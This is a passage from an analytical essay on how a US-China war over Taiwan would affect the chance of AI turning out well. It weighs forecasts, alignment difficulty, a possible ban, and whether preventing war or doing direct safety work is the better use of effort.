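The mistake can also make war look less harmful than it is. Slow progress leaves more years in which a war could start. If the chance of war were 10% with fast progress and 30% with slow, AI would turn out well in 65% of the worlds with a war and 69% of the peaceful ones. That gap is only four percentage points, even though war would still lower the chance of a good outcome by 10.

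Expert forecasts suggest that the speed of AI progress matters enough for this to be a serious problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 on the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If those figures are right, and the chances of each speed and of war match the table, such a catastrophe would happen in 8% of worlds with a war and 5.5% of peaceful ones, even if war had no effect on AI.

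Analysts should adjust for how fast AI was advancing before the war, but not for changes in speed that the war caused. A war over Taiwan could slow AI down, and comparing only worlds in which AI advances at the same speed would leave out that effect. In the table, a war that turned fast progress into slow would raise the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70%, even though war lowers that chance at either speed.

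### What forecasters have estimated so far

*The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024), a series on the forecasting platform Metaculus, covers tension between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of AI chips. In a pair of its questions, 19 forecasters put the chance that China will invade Taiwan at 10% if China disavows the use of force and 41% if it doesn't. Much of the gap probably arises because a government willing to make that promise would already have little intention of invading, though the promise itself might also restrain Beijing a little.

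Dynomight describes the same problem with a bet on whether there would be a nuclear war if President Trump sent American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Bettors would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting, but they would also take the order as a sign that Trump was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. Asking about an event next week and an outcome months later would rule out the outcome causing the event, but it would not remove the effect of the president's mood. Some readers replied that such markets might still identify the best choice even if their numbers are wrong. That would be little help here, because weighing peace against safety research requires estimating the size of the effect.

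Other forecasts estimate the chance of war as a result of AI. In Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, 36 forecasters gave a 10% chance, and a later listing next to a related question by will_aldred (2024) showed 8%. The title seems to cover a war that started before or after AGI. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* stood at 22%, and the page listed the approach of AGI among the factors making a war more likely.

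There seems to be no public forecast of how well transformative AI would turn out if the great powers went to war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks mainly for forecasts of when AI would arrive if there were a war. The play-money market on a war between China and Taiwan is also about how quickly AI would arrive.

*Formosa*, an essay by McGuire and Ottinger on the danger of an invasion of Taiwan, comes closest to the missing forecast. McGuire, who did the analysis, starts with a 10% chance that AI or a pandemic will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, with AI accounting for seven of the ten percentage points. He then assumes that people could remove 40% of this risk, that three quarters of the removable part depends on international coordination, and that 65% of that depends on the United States and China. Together, the two countries could therefore reduce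 the risk by about two percentage points. He guesses that an invasion would prevent about a third of that reduction, or 0.64 points.

If AI's share of the increase matches its share of the original risk, an invasion would add about 0.45 points to the risk from AI. McGuire does estimate what an invasion would cause, but he says he made up the numbers in this chain. He also leaves out the possibility that a war would push governments to rush AI. He lists the chance of an AI catastrophe after an invasion among the forecasts he would still like to get.

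Adding more routes from war to catastrophe would not necessarily improve such an estimate. When McGuire split a nuclear war between the United States and China into seven scenarios, their probabilities added up to more than the 2% he had given such a war overall. Kempkey and colleagues point out that an analyst can count the same danger twice when two routes share a cause, such as the spread of powerful AI. But treating the routes separately can also make the total too low if they make each other worse. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate how much a smaller war raises the risk of losing control of AI, because they think a figure would be falsely precise.

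### A question that would help

A better question would describe one crisis with two possible endings. For example, an American and a Chinese warship collide near Taiwan in March 2027. The two governments either settle the dispute within a week or enter a war that kills at least 10,000 soldiers in six months. Forecasters would estimate, for each ending, the chance that by 2050 AI has killed a tenth of humanity or permanently escaped human control.

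Both versions start with the same leaders, the same AI systems and the same mistrust, and the war does not begin because of AI. The difference between the two answers should be close to the effect of the war, including any effect on the speed of AI development. Forecasters would have to be told to assume that the crisis could have gone either way, or they might treat the war as a sign that the leaders were unusually reckless. This estimate would not apply directly to a war that one side launched to stop the other from building AGI.

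*Long list of AI questions* makes this kind of comparison on a narrower subject. It asks how much less computing power a dollar would buy for training AI after a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, "relative to a no invasion scenario".

Nobody could score a forecast about 2050 for a long time, so the survey should also ask about things that people could check within a year or two of the crisis. These might include how long companies test new models before releasing them, whether the American and Chinese governments still use their channel for AI incidents, and how many chips each country can buy. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes a similar project by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which wrote three scenarios for AI and US-China tensions and had forecasters predict measurable signs of each, such as the level of trade between the two countries.

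In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed a way to choose informative forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled general forecasters to find 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about AI risk. A similar exercise could show which early effects of a war would best help forecasters predict how AI will turn out.

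### The effect depends on how hard alignment is

Nobody knows how hard it is to align a superintelligence, so we could not estimate how much war would change the odds of a good outcome even if we could perfectly forecast its effects on budgets, talks and chips. This table, again with invented figures, covers three possible levels of difficulty.

| How hard alignment is | Chance | Good outcome in peace | Good outcome with a war | Contribution to the effect of war |
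|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 95% | 90% | 1.5 points |
| Middling | 40% | 60% | 25% | 14 points |
| Nearly hopeless | 30% | 5% | 3% | 0.6 points |
| Overall | 100% | 54% | 38% | 16 points |

War does not change how hard the problem is, so the three chances are the same in war and peace. The whole 16-point difference is therefore an effect of war, unlike the 16-point gap in the earlier example.

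Nearly all of the effect comes from the case where alignment is neither easy nor nearly hopeless, because that is when extra time and care matter most. The size of a lead also matters most in that case.

Someone who gave the middling case an 80% chance and the other two 10% each would estimate an effect of about 29 points. Putting the 80% on the easy case instead would give about eight points, and putting it on the nearly hopeless case would give about six. So people who disagree about how much great-power war matters may actually disagree about how hard alignment is.

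### If alignment is nearly hopeless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assign most of the probability to the nearly hopeless case. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue in their book that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* reports that Yudkowsky would call the book a success only if it helped bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down.

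On this view, friendlier relations between the countries building superintelligence would hardly improve the odds, but world politics could still matter a great deal by making a ban possible. Suppose superintelligence built soon has a 3% chance of turning out well, in war or peace, and a lasting ban would raise that chance to 60% by giving researchers several decades. If governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on such a ban in peace and a 2% chance during a war, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 14% in peace and 4% in war, and the difference comes entirely from how likely a ban is.

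Yudkowsky and Soares think what leaders believe about AI matters more than whether they like each other. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues much as Ord does that leaders who understood the danger would sign a treaty out of fear for their own lives. It adds that countries in the treaty might have to use force against a country that insisted on building superintelligence, even at the risk of war. In their view, then, a limited war could improve the odds if it enforced a ban, but a great-power war that ended a ban would be a disaster.

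The risk of war and the risk of losing control of AI need not rise together, judging by the ratings Barnett and Scher (2025) give four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate the risk of war high both if the US government races for dominance and if rival states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They rate the risk of losing control high in the race but only medium in the standoff, which slows AI development. If governments mostly leave AI companies alone, they rate the risk of war medium and the risk of losing control high. They prefer a worldwide halt, which they rate low on both risks.

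Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and considers its case unproven. But a reader who is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right still has reason to care about war. If we give their view even odds and otherwise use the chances in the table, the estimated effect of war is about 13 points, partly because war affects the chance of a ban and partly because it affects the quality of safety work.

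### Is preventing war the best use of effort?

The benefit for AI of an attempt to prevent war is the effect of war on the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of war. If the effect is 16 points, cutting the chance of war by five percentage points would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.8 points. The same cut would add 0.5 points with the 10-point effect from the earlier example, and about 0.02 points with the 0.45-point effect implied by McGuire's figures for an invasion. The answer therefore depends heavily on the size of the effect, although the 0.45-point figure covers only lost cooperation and only catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

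Direct safety work could easily do better. If researchers found a method that moved five percentage points of probability from the middling case to the easy one in the table of alignment difficulty, the chance of a good outcome would rise by 1.75 points in peace and 3.25 points in war. The gain is greater in war because hurried developers benefit most from a method that is easy to use. Moving five points from the nearly hopeless case to the middling one would add 2.75 points in peace but only 1.1 in war, since wartime developers would still often fail in that case. Someone who expects a war therefore has more reason to make promising methods quick and easy to apply.

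The comparison also depends on how much effort it takes to reduce the risk of war. Stephen Clare's estimates suggest that war is a significant but uncertain source of existential risk, yet he has doubted that people new to the problem should prioritise preventing it. Many governments and organisations already work on it, and it is often unclear which policies would help. McGuire replies that the options are clearer for a particular conflict, such as one over Taiwan.

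McGuire estimates that doubling Taiwan's defence budget would cost $17 billion a year and guesses that it would halve the chance of an invasion. He calculates that this would cost about $2,600 per life saved, compared with roughly $5,000 for the best health charities. But he counts only one year of spending, while his invasion forecast covers ten. Counting all ten years would raise the cost to about $26,000 per life. On the other hand, he assumes that any catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, which may understate the value of the spending. He also thinks that cheap drones and mines could deter China for less.

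The spending could even make an invasion more likely. A reader with relatives in Taiwan, commenting on the forum version of *An invasion of Taiwan is uncomfortably likely*, suggested that China is willing to wait because it believes time is on its side. A sudden increase in Taiwanese or American strength might persuade it to invade sooner.

Few organisations could change the chance of a great-power war by as much as five percentage points. Even with the 16-point effect, an organisation that reduced that chance by 0.05 points would raise the chance of a good outcome from AI by less than 0.01 points. Preventing a war would also save the people it would have killed, which may be reason enough to work on it. But someone whose only aim is to make AI go well would generally need an unusually good opportunity in peace work to choose it over safety work.

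### Actions that help in any setting

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can look for policies that would work across many of them. The same test is useful for world politics, where an action is a safer choice if it would help in a calm world, during a rivalry, during a great-power war and after one.

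Preparing to stop dangerous AI work does fairly well on this test. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and halt it if they decide to. They point out that this would also help against terrorism and other threats, so it should appeal even to people who are not worried about alignment. During a war, each side could still shut down a dangerous system of its own. After the war, a peace settlement could use inspection methods that engineers had already developed.

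Plans for an AI emergency, and alignment methods and safety tests that are quick to apply, also seem useful under any conditions. Channels for warning a rival about accidents have few downsides in calm times and matter more in a rivalry, though they may fail in a war. Kempkey and colleagues suggest concentrating on problems that appear on several routes to catastrophe, including unreliable information and too little time for leaders to make decisions. They judge only the direction of most effects, not the size, so their list is a guide to which problems to examine.

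Some popular measures help only in certain conditions. Chip controls, for example, may help during a rivalry but damage good relations in a calmer world. Improving computer security also has mixed effects. Barnett and Scher note that a standoff based on sabotage requires security strong enough to keep powerful AI from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work.

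An action that helps only in peace can be better than one that helps in both peace and war. Suppose the chance of war is 20%. An agreement that raises the chance of a good outcome by three percentage points in peace, and not at all in war, raises it by 2.4 points on average. That is more than a safeguard that adds 1.5 points in either case. The agreement is the better choice as long as the chance of war is below 50%. A government that could work on only one at a time might also do better to start with the agreement, because it could still build the safeguard alone if relations broke down.
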